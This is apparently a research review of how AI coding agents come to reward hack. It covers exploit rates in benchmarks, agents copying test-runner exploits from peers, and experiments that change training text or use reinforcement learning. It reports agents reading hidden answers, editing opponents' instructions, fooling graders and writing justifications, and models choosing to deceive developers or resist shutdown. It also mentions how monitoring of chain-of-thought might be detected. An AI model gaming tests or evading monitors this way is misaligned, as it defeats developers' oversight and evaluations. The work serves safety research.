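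Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the instructions gave its location and in no run at any other level. They were clearly able to open a file and use the answer in it. The simplest explanation is that at the other levels they never looked for such a file, so the exploit was not among the options they generated. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar with facts. A classifier often picked a correct answer that the model had never generated.

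But an instruction that gives a file's location may also suggest that the agent is allowed to open it. Researchers could test this by showing the agent the file's name in a folder listing at the start, without mentioning it in the instructions. If the two models still read the file every time, salience would explain the result. If they didn't, the apparent permission probably mattered more.

The type of exploit matters too. These are some of the results from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, as shares of runs of three consecutive games:

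| Model | Reading a hidden solution | Using a bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions | Editing the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but used a bug in more than a quarter of its runs. It looks like the safest model in the table if only hidden solutions are tested, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does if only bugs are tested. Averaging over the four types hides this difference, because GPT-5.4 averages 8.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.2%, even though GPT-5.4 used bugs more than three times as often.

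The reason for GPT-5.4's pattern is unclear. Reading an answer file looks like cheating to almost anyone, so post-training may have made it unlikely, whereas a move that the game accepts can look legal. The two types also appeared in partly different games, which may have differed in difficulty.

### After the first exploit

In another experiment, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in their context. They often needed several games to find the solution file. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again, and the researchers call this behaviour "addictive".

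Memory is enough to explain the result, without the craving that the word suggests. After the first exploit, the context contains the file's location and a record that reading it worked. It also contains a precedent, a game in which the same player read the answer, and language models tend to continue a text the way it began. Researchers could separate these two explanations by moving the file between games, which would make the old location useless but leave the precedent in place.

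Whatever causes an agent to repeat an exploit, the repetition makes tests on single games misleading. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of discovering an exploit in each game and always repeats it afterwards. A developer who tests single games will measure an exploit rate of 5%, but in the tenth game of a series the rate will be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Shortcuts the agent doesn't need

BaitBench, the benchmark that Prasad and colleagues built, asks what happens when an honest solution is available. In one of its tasks, the agent must predict a number for each row of a table, and the rows come in groups, such as several readings from one device. The number to predict is

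y = β·x + b + noise

where β·x is a pattern that the agent can learn from the features x, and b is an offset specific to the group. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can raise its public score by looking up a group's past values. The hidden test contains new groups, for which only the learned pattern helps. A large gap between the public and hidden scores therefore reveals the shortcut.

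Agents took this shortcut in 82.5% of runs, and in 72.5% of runs they took another that relied on near-copies of the test rows. In the third task the labels were coin flips, so the honest result was to report that there was nothing to learn. The exploit rate on that task was only 16.3%. This suggests that an impossible task doesn't always lead to more exploits, although the judges were lenient toward agents that read the test labels but submitted a clean solution.

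Whether the group shortcut is an exploit is debatable when the prompt doesn't mention validity. Looking up a device's past values is sensible if the finished model will be used on the same devices, and the agent's stated goal was simply the lowest possible error. But this justification hardly applies to agents that received the rule against invalid shortcuts, which explicitly excluded gains from overlapping groups and duplicated rows. Those agents used shortcuts only slightly less often than agents that didn't receive the rule.

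Prasad and colleagues also paired runs of the same model on the same data, one with the rule and one without. Of the 552 pairs, the agent used a shortcut in both runs in 282, in neither run in 188, only without the rule in 55, and only with it in 27. Among the pairs with a shortcut in both runs, the rule raised the share of agents that questioned their method's validity from 9.7% to 26.5%, but their solutions were still invalid.

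### What awareness in exploit runs can show

Two language-model judges agreed that 681 of the 1,258 runs used an exploit. A third model then read what the agents had written in those runs. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its validity. The agent presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 291 of these 404 runs and questioned its validity in only 113.

A broader count that includes general remarks about overfitting reaches 92.4%, and the figures of 88% or more for individual agents come from this count. Such remarks are routine in machine learning, so an agent can make one without having noticed the planted flaw. The 59.3% figure is better evidence that agents often recognised the particular shortcut they submitted.

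It does not show that recognition makes an exploit more likely, because Prasad and colleagues coded awareness only in runs that used one. Suppose agents recognised the shortcut in 10% of the other 577 runs. Then 87% of all the runs with recognition used the exploit, compared with 35% of those without, and recognition would look like a warning sign. If the figure was 90% instead, only 44% of runs with recognition used the exploit, compared with 83% of those without, and recognition would look like a protection. The published 59.3% fits both cases. (Some of the 577 are runs on which the judges disagreed, but that doesn't affect the point.)

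An agent's silence about a shortcut is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have noticed the shortcut and rejected it, which would be the best outcome. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to look for rejected ideas in the reasoning of honest runs, or ask each agent about the shortcut afterwards in a separate conversation.

### Solutions copied from another agent

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* showed worked exploits to agents that had not been using them. The researchers first trained small open models to serve as source agents that produced exploits by habit. They began with synthetic document training, which is further training on machine-written articles that state chosen facts. The articles, about 47,000 of them, described ways of fooling a test runner and called them misaligned. The researchers then gave the models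 ordinary instruction training, with text about exploits removed, and finally reinforcement learning with a test runner that these methods could fool.

Two of the resulting agents served as sources. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually added a supporting file that interfered with the tests. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, usually cut the test run short.

The researchers then gave each of 14 other models a programming problem, along with three, five or ten solutions that a source had written for different problems. In the prompt, they described these as reference solutions from the team's shared library that had all passed the automated grader. A new solution counted as an exploit only if it contained one of three known methods, passed the flawed test runner and failed a strict one. The researchers checked 400 of the solutions counted as exploits by hand and confirmed them all.

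| Model | 3 references from the Qwen source | 5 references | 10 references | 10 references from the Gemma source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

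Two controls show that the effect requires a source with both document training and reinforcement learning. When the source had only been trained on documents about exploits, no model used an exploit in more than 2.1% of its solutions. When the source had only the reinforcement learning, the rate was zero throughout. The controls also give a baseline for the models that received the references. Under the same prompt, with references that presumably contained few exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in at most 1% of its solutions.

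### Whether the examples teach, remind or permit

An example of an exploit could affect a model in three ways. It could supply know-how that the model lacked, make a familiar exploit salient, or suggest that exploits are acceptable on this team. The examples in this study did all three at once, since each was a working exploit that no one had requested, with a note that it had passed.

New know-how probably doesn't fully explain the effect. A model needs only one working example to copy an exploit, yet Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 51.5% to 84.9% as the number of references grew from three to ten. Part of the rise could come from a better chance of seeing at least one exploit, though three references from a source that relies on exploits would usually include one already. Repetition may also have made the exploit look like normal practice.

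The type of exploit mattered more than the number of examples. With the Gemma source, Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 15% and 19% however many references it saw. The researchers point out that the Qwen source's extra file looks like reusable test equipment, whereas code that cuts the run short has no apparent connection to the problem. Both are easy to copy, so the difference is probably due to how legitimate they look.

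Researchers could separate the effects of know-how, salience and permission by changing only the note attached to the code. If the note said that a reviewer had rejected the solution for cheating, the model would still see how the exploit works and be reminded of it, but the example would no longer imply permission to use it. If the model still proposed the exploit often, that would be evidence against permission as the explanation, while a rate near zero would be strong evidence for it. Researchers could also test know-how and salience without any precedent by describing the flaw in a bug report that shows no solution using it.

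After reinforcement learning under a prompt that condemned reward hacking, one of the small Qwen models still correctly identified the methods as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers asked about a solution it was considering, it more often described the exploit as a safeguard against reward hacking. This is another reason to look beyond know-how, since the model kept the knowledge but applied it differently to its own work.

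### A capable model that did not copy

Several small models also ignored the exploits, but they may have failed to understand or reproduce them. GPT-5.5 matters more because it is a strong programmer. It had working examples in view and a note that they had passed, but it used an exploit in fewer than 1% of its first attempts. If know-how and salience were enough to produce an exploit, GPT-5.5 should have had one of the highest rates.

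Another experiment shows that GPT-5.5 could copy the exploits. When its first attempt failed, the researchers returned the error messages and let it try again several times. It used an exploit in about 4% to 30% of these conversations, depending on the source and the number of references. The figures cover only problems it had failed at first, and each conversation gave it several chances. But even spread over seven further attempts, a rate of 25% comes to about 4% per attempt, roughly ten times its usual first-attempt rate. The low first-attempt rate therefore reflects what the model tends to do when its work on a problem is going well.

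Failure alone doesn't seem to have been enough in this setting. In a related experiment, one agent wrote a plan and another turned it into code, with up to 16 attempts and error messages after each failure. With an honest planner, none of the 13 models tested used one of the three exploits on more than 1% of problems. When the Qwen source wrote and revised the plans, the rates ranged from 2% to 41%. (GPT-5.5 was not among the 13, and the count leaves out other exploits, such as writing the expected answers into the code.)

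Showing a model an honest solution can also keep it from submitting an exploit it has been shown. The researchers gave models four candidate solutions, one from a source agent and three from other models, and asked for a final version. On problems where only the source's solution had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted an exploit 23% of the time with the Qwen source and 43% with the Gemma source. When at least one of the other solutions had also passed, it did so less than 1% of the time. The problems without an honest solution were presumably harder, but the model had an exploit to copy in both cases.

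### When copied exploits spread

The researchers also built chains in which each agent learned from the passing solutions of the one before. Suppose a small share x of those solutions are exploits and each agent sees k of them. The chance that one of the k is an exploit is about kx. If an agent that sees one exploit produces one itself with probability θ₁, new exploits appear at a rate of about kθ₁x. Other passing solutions appear at a rate u₀, the agent's success rate when it has seen no exploits. The share of exploits in the next set of passing solutions is then about Rx, where

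R = kθ₁ / u₀

Exploits spread from a small start if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Say an agent sees five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying an exploit when one of the five is an exploit. If it solves 80% of problems without exploits, R is about 0.6, but if it solves only 20%, R is 2.5. The chance of copying is the same in both cases, but on harder problems there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the exploits.

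For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the researchers estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when code comments justified the exploit, and below 1 without such comments. This is some evidence that agents respond to apparent permission as well as the method itself, although the two sets of solutions may have differed in other ways. The justifications became more frequent and more persuasive along these chains, although no one had asked for them.

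The formula also predicts that extra honest solutions should stop the spread. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the researchers calculated that the exploits would start to die out when about 53% of the candidate solutions came from an added honest supply. In the tests, the exploits persisted at 36% and declined at 53%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing them on by the third agent.

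## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can also change a model's training text and compare the resulting models. This directly tests the link between corpus prevalence and behaviour, although prevalence is hard to measure.

### How much of the web is about security

The closest thing to a measurement of how common exploits are is the share of web text about computer security. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) searched for such text to build a security assistant. They used FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2013 to 2024 with about 15 trillion tokens. They trained a small language model to recognise security text, and it picked out about 125 million documents with 89.8 billion tokens, or roughly 0.6% of the collection.

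Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, ran a different classifier on FineWeb. They trained it on security texts from reputable sources and on random web pages, and it gave every document a score between 0 and 1. Documents that scored above 0.003 contained 15.3 billion tokens, about 0.1% of FineWeb, while those above 0.9 contained 1.21 billion, or about 0.008%. The researchers used GPT-4o to check samples from each range of scores, and chose the 0.003 cut-off because most of the sampled documents below it were not about security. Removing near-copies cut the 15.3 billion tokens to 2.57 billion.

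Estimates for the same collection therefore differ by a factor of more than 70, depending on the classifier and cut-off. Keyword searches can also overcount. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for security content with 795 keywords, in which common words such as "sandbox", "policy" and "secure" produced many false positives.

Even a perfect classifier for security text would not measure how common exploits are. It would count product pages and password advice, and it would correctly leave out exploits such as tax loopholes and cheating in exams.

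Suryanto and colleagues then deliberately increased the share of security text in training. They trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model further on about 11.8 billion tokens, mostly from the filtered web pages, and then on security conversations. The resulting model scored up to 5.59 points higher than comparable models on security benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge, skills and the use of security tools, so the scores show a gain in know-how but don't show whether the assistant proposes exploits more often.

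### Why text over-records the unusual

An exact count of exploits in text would still not show how often people use them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

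They attribute this to what people expect of each other in conversation. Speakers leave out what their listeners already know and report what will interest them. The bias also varies by genre, for example between sports pages and encyclopaedias.

Discussions of programming probably make exploits look more common than they are. A programmer who discovers that the test runner is broken may write a bug report or a blog post, while one who fixes a function in the normal way has nothing to report. Collections of code should have less of this bias, because they also contain ordinary functions that nobody discussed. If so, an exploit could be overrepresented in text about programming but fairly rare in code, which is the text that most resembles an agent's job.

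It is unclear whether language models inherit the bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests it as one reason why models are good at telling impossible events from possible ones but poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones. However, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that larger models partly overcome it. In their example, Google's collection of digitised books contains "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because few writers mention that a banana is yellow, and RoBERTa, an older, smaller model, ranked green first.

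Liu and colleagues asked larger models for the typical colours of 521 objects. Choosing the colour that appears most often next to the object's name in books gave the right answer for 36% of the objects. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was right for 65% after seeing five examples. For objects with only one typical colour, the figures were 44% and 81%. Larger PaLM models also gave answers closer to human judgements and slightly further from the book counts.

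Liu and colleagues consider the word "most" as one possible explanation, since their question asked what colour most bananas are. People who write about green bananas rarely claim that most bananas are green, so a model that has learned how writers use "most" can discount those mentions. As with the invented corpora A and C, the overall frequency doesn't determine what a good model will predict in a particular context.

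### Two sets of documents with opposite claims

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it hack. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of articles about reward hacking, reinforcement learning and the pursuit of reward, with related keywords about equally common in both. Claude was described as prone to reward hacking in one set, and as always doing what the user wanted and never hacking in the other. Neither set contained a demonstration of a hack.

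After pretraining, the researchers trained separate copies of several models on two sets of synthetic documents, one in which Claude hacks and one in which it doesn't. They then gave the models tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults, and a language model judged whether each answer was a hack. In the largest model, the hacking rate was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after the documents in which Claude hacks, and 3.5% after those in which it doesn't. In a model from the smaller Haiku family, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%.

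Both sets of documents made reward hacking a much more common topic in the model's training text. If prevalence alone determined behaviour, both should have changed the rate of reward hacking in the same direction. Instead, the results depended on what the documents claimed about Claude. Similarly, a model learned to answer in German from statements about an assistant called Pangolin.

Before the extra training, the largest model reasoned about how to gain reward in 0.5% of its answers. This rose to 7.3% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and to 2.2% after training on those in which Claude doesn't. The second set therefore made such reasoning about four times as common, while making hacks about a quarter rarer. Hu and colleagues attribute this increase to documents which stated that following the user's wishes is the best way to get reward. A monitor that counted mentions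 of reward in the model's reasoning would have flagged the model trained on the second set as more dangerous than the original.

The hack counts need some caution because the criteria included whether a review was unrealistically positive, and an ordinary model could meet some of them innocently. The researchers also ran a test with a much clearer exploit. They gave the Haiku models programming problems and the grading code, with comments that described a flaw in it. By then, the models had also had a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. They tried to use the flaw in 0.02% of cases without the documents, 0.09% with the documents in which Claude hacks, and 0.01% with the other documents. The prompt gave all the models the information they needed to use the flaw, but they hardly ever tried. Similarly, in the later study of copied exploits, a source agent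 trained only on documents passed on almost no exploits.

The pattern had exceptions. One of the larger models didn't hack more after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and the researchers don't know why. The smallest model didn't hack less after the opposite set, perhaps because it often failed to stay on the task. The two sets were different sizes, about 150 million and 92 million tokens, although most of the change came within the first 59 million.

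More realistic post-training removed the attempts to fool the grading code, or left so few that they could have been due to chance. Smaller effects, such as a slightly higher rate of ordinary hacks, remained after some kinds of post-training. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. They also note that they used a very large volume of text on a single subject, which makes the effect easier to detect but provides little evidence about the effect of a few news stories scattered through a normal corpus.

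### Good and bad examples of AI conduct

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They filtered the text using a list of terms, which also caught hostile descriptions of other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents, and they replaced these with repeats of the remaining text.

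Two further models were trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents that made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, for example by deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown. The other model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in the same situations. Both sets included news articles, research papers and film plots.

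To test the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with a choice between two actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The rest were held out to see whether any effect would carry over. These are the shares of bad choices before post-training:

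| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A hypothetical corpus shows how this could happen without removing any bad examples. Suppose it has 100 passages in which an AI system faces such a choice, and the system behaves badly in 45 of them. If developers add 400 passages in which it behaves well, the probability of bad behavior given that an AI system faces the choice falls from 45% to 9% (45 out of 500).

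Counting doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, however. By the same arithmetic, 400 added passages of bad conduct would raise the share to 445 out of 500, or 89%. The real model chose badly only 51% of the time, and its choices in the held-out situations didn't change. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for several of the patterns in their results.

They suggest why adding good examples worked better than filtering. In the good examples, the AI system often considers the bad action and then explains why it won't take it. The filtered model was trained on hardly any text about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it had no such reasons to draw on. When it had to choose, it presumably relied on text about people, who also lie and protect themselves. A model trained with both the filtering and the good examples did about as well as one trained with the good examples alone,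 which fits this explanation.

The added documents closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 of each kind for every situation they covered, so the 9% partly reflects practice on those situations. The held-out questions are better evidence, although the same language model wrote them in the same format. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per model. As in *PropensityBench*, the test supplies both actions, so it doesn't measure salience.

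All four models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text made bad choices 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about bad conduct did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although it had done worse before post-training. The amount of added text mattered less than its timing. Adding good examples only in an extra stage at the end took about a tenth as many tokens and gave 15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout pretraining.

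This post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, which is the stage most likely to reward exploits, so it is unclear whether the benefit would survive it.

### Documents that changed opinions but not later behaviour

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested documents against that kind of training. A model that learns to reward hack during reinforcement learning can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. This is known as emergent misalignment. Developers can often prevent it by stating in the training prompts that hacking is acceptable for the task, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still hacks, but its behaviour elsewhere stays much the same. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could teach a model in advance that hacking is acceptable for the task.

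Researchers wrote about 56,000 documents, totalling some 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Judged by its answers, the model then believed this claim. It described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, applied the idea to related questions, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks.

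Reinforcement learning on programming tasks with faulty tests then taught the model to hack almost every time, and it still became broadly misaligned. The documents made the misalignment worse. Runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined score from 0 to 1, while runs with neither documents nor inoculation prompts ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompts and no documents scored about as low as runs in which the model never learned to hack.

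The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner. They both described and praised hacks, so either know-how or approval could explain this. However, the prompts already hinted at the available exploits, which should have reduced any advantage in know-how.

Jose and Stastny ran another experiment to check that documents could influence later training at all. They wrote documents that linked reward hacking with ethical positions that had no obvious connection to it. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to hack adopted those positions. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can replace an existing one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. They suspect that their 56,000 documents even strengthened that association by mentioning hacking so often.

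A sentence in the prompt therefore did what 200 million tokens of training text could not. It changed what hacking implied about the model in the task at hand. The documents had to outweigh everything else the model had read about people who cheat, and the model's favourable answers to questions about hacking were a poor predictor of whether the documents would do so.

This result also matters for Tice's good examples, because a model that makes good choices in a questionnaire may behave differently after further training. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared during later post-training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. In Tice's study, the model trained on good examples kept its advantage through post-training, so the size of the benefit probably depends on the later training. Tice and colleagues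 also found that their good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Removing know-how

The documents in these experiments were mostly about what AI systems do or ought to do. Filtering out technical information is a different intervention, and there is good evidence that it works. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They chose biology as a test case for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain to undo the safeguards developers added in post-training.

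Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version for the last stage of training sent them to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text.

The standard benchmark for the models' biology knowledge has four possible answers to each question, and always choosing the longest gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately, so that it can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was unaffected.

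The ignorance was also hard to reverse. The researchers trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Their ignorance lasted more than ten times as long under this training as that of models protected only by post-training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards. This suggests that post-training hid know-how that remained in the model, whereas filtering kept most of it from forming.

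But the filtered models could use the information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information.

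Filtering exploits out of the training text has a serious limitation. In many of the prompt and task experiments, agents found the exploit in a file or read about it in the instructions, so filtering would not have hidden it from them. Filtering can still help if an agent needs background knowledge to recognise a flaw, but that knowledge may be ordinary programming knowledge. For example, anyone who knows how to stop a program early can work out that stopping it before the tests run might prevent a failure. A filter broad enough to remove such knowledge would also make the agent much less useful.

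O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with errors by adding machine-written versions of the biology texts that contained false information. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on biology tests, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them pick out plausible answers.

### More toxic text and better control

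Filtering may also have a drawback, because a model that has read little about a kind of behaviour may be worse at recognising and avoiding it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models' output less toxic.

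One of these was steering, which shifts some of a model's activations away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes. The results for the clean model and the model with 10% forum text are below, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means more toxic:

| Method | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
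| Post-training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any intervention, training on more toxic text produced a more toxic model. But with any of the interventions, the model trained on the forum was less toxic than the one trained on clean text. Strong steering made the forum-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so its score of 2.6 somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The comparison holds without that score, because the forum-trained model was less toxic under weak steering than the clean one was under strong steering, and its predictions were damaged less.

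Li and colleagues explain this by how a network represents a rare concept. A model represents more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts' directions overlap. If toxic language is rare in the training text, its direction overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing against it disturbs them too. With more examples, the concept gets a more distinct direction. They saw this overlap shrink in a very small network trained on artificial sequences as they added examples of a rare kind. In the language models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained on the forum.

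With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% forum text and then shrank. Ordinary supervised training gained very little from the added text, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. The study used small models and examined a property of language that is visible in a single sentence. An exploit can be spread over several steps that each look harmless, so it may not have a comparable direction to steer along.

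### Filtering methods and filtering stories

Critics of filtering, including Li and colleagues, argue that models sometimes need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues don't dispute this for behaviour such as toxicity. They propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails for propensities, which don't require such knowledge. This would explain why removing technical biology had a lasting effect while models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

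Tice's filtered model doesn't quite fit this rule. Removing discussion of AI reduced its bad choices from 45% to 31%, and those choices reflect a propensity, not technical knowledge. The rule may need to be weaker. Filtering can shift a propensity, but the model still has to learn how to behave from what remains in the corpus, and adding examples teaches it more reliably.

The effect of training on text about exploits depends largely on whether the text explains a method or tells a story about who used it. A manual that explains how a type of test runner fails supplies know-how, even if nobody in it cheats, so a developer who removes it should expect the model to know less. A novel in which an AI system deceives its makers may contain no usable method, but it gives the model an example of how AI systems behave. Removing the novel should leave the model with fewer examples to follow, good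 or bad.

The case for removing methods from the training text is strongest for long, specialised procedures that few documents describe and that an agent wouldn't come across during its work. It is weak for simple tricks that follow from ordinary programming. Removal also has a drawback, because developers want models to find flaws in code and notice when a solution has been faked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer could filter the training text, then let only trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. This relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt, which also limits filtering as a defence.

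The evidence for removing stories about AI systems that cheat is weaker. Filtering helped less than adding good examples, and it had no obvious further benefit when those examples were present. Tice and colleagues recommend adding good examples, putting existing accounts of bad conduct in a better context, and filtering only particularly harmful material. One candidate for filtering is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's chain of thought, since it could help a model detect when someone is reading its reasoning. Such discussion describes a method, even though it usually appears in articles about AI misbehaviour.

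Many real documents combine a story about an exploit with some know-how. A news report about a model that cheated at chess describes what the model did and roughly how, so a filter that removes the report removes both. The document experiments have the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues came closest to separating the two, by keeping the subject the same and changing only what the documents said about Claude's behavior.

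A fuller test would train a separate model on each of four sets of documents about the same flaw. Two sets would explain how the flaw works, and two would only mention that it exists. In one set of each pair, an AI system would use the flaw, and in the other it would report it. Researchers would then use direct questions to measure how much know-how each model had gained, and ordinary programming jobs to measure how often it proposed the exploit. If know-how drives proposals, the models trained on the explanations should propose the exploit more often, regardless of what the AI system did in the documents. If the AI system's behavior matters more, the models trained on documents in which it reports the flaw should rarely propose the exploit, even when they can explain exactly how it works.

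## Reinforcement learning experiments: how a rarely proposed exploit becomes common

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, documents about reward hacking raised attempts to fool the grading code from 0.02% to 0.09%. Reinforcement learning on flawed tests can make an exploit that starts out this rare appear in most of a model's answers.

### Why the model has to produce the exploit first

A common version of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Beigi and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

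A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, and one exploit passes and scores 1. The exploit's advantage is about 2.6, and each honest attempt's is about −0.4. If four of the honest attempts also pass, each passing attempt, including the exploit, has an advantage of only about 0.8. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

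Reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce an exploit that the model never produces. A training run of 1,000 steps with 64 attempts per step gives 64,000 attempts. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt has a 99.8% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 1 in 10 million has a chance of about 0.6%. A test of 1,000 attempts before training would probably not reveal either exploit.

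A single appearance may not be enough to make the exploit common. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exploit appears about once every 156 steps, and rewards for honest solutions in between could cancel the small boost it received. At 1% it appears in about half of the steps, and at 10% in nearly all of them, so exploit rates tend to rise slowly at first and then suddenly.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from the AI company Prime Intellect, shows a rare behavior becoming common with a very simple exploit. The researchers asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and reached half of them after 11 training steps. "Ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% when training ended after 100 steps.

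Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, because rare ones just take longer to emerge. That holds for exploits that appear during training, but the experiment didn't test very rare ones. With 128 stories per step, even a word that stayed at 0.16% would have appeared about 20 times in the run. A word with a probability of one in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing.

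### Accidental exploits and competing rewards

A model can produce an exploit without thinking of it as one. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and tested it on exploits of other types. The first checkpoint, a copy of the model saved early in training, used an exploit in about 3 of 10,000 attempts. A slightly later checkpoint produced 56 exploits, and in 62.5% of them the reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Once exploits had become common, this share fell to 16.7% of 192, so exploiting, which had looked accidental at first, now looked deliberate.

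This was supervised training on examples, but the same thing could happen in reinforcement learning, which would reward an accidental exploit as much as a deliberate one. Accidental exploits also make the probability of rare exploits hard to estimate. The researchers tried to estimate it by starting the model's reasoning with text about exploiting the problem and correcting for how improbable that text was. At early checkpoints, the estimates were between about 100 and 100,000 times too low, largely because this method missed accidental exploits. A developer could not rely on such an estimate to confirm that an exploit's probability was below 1 in 10 million.

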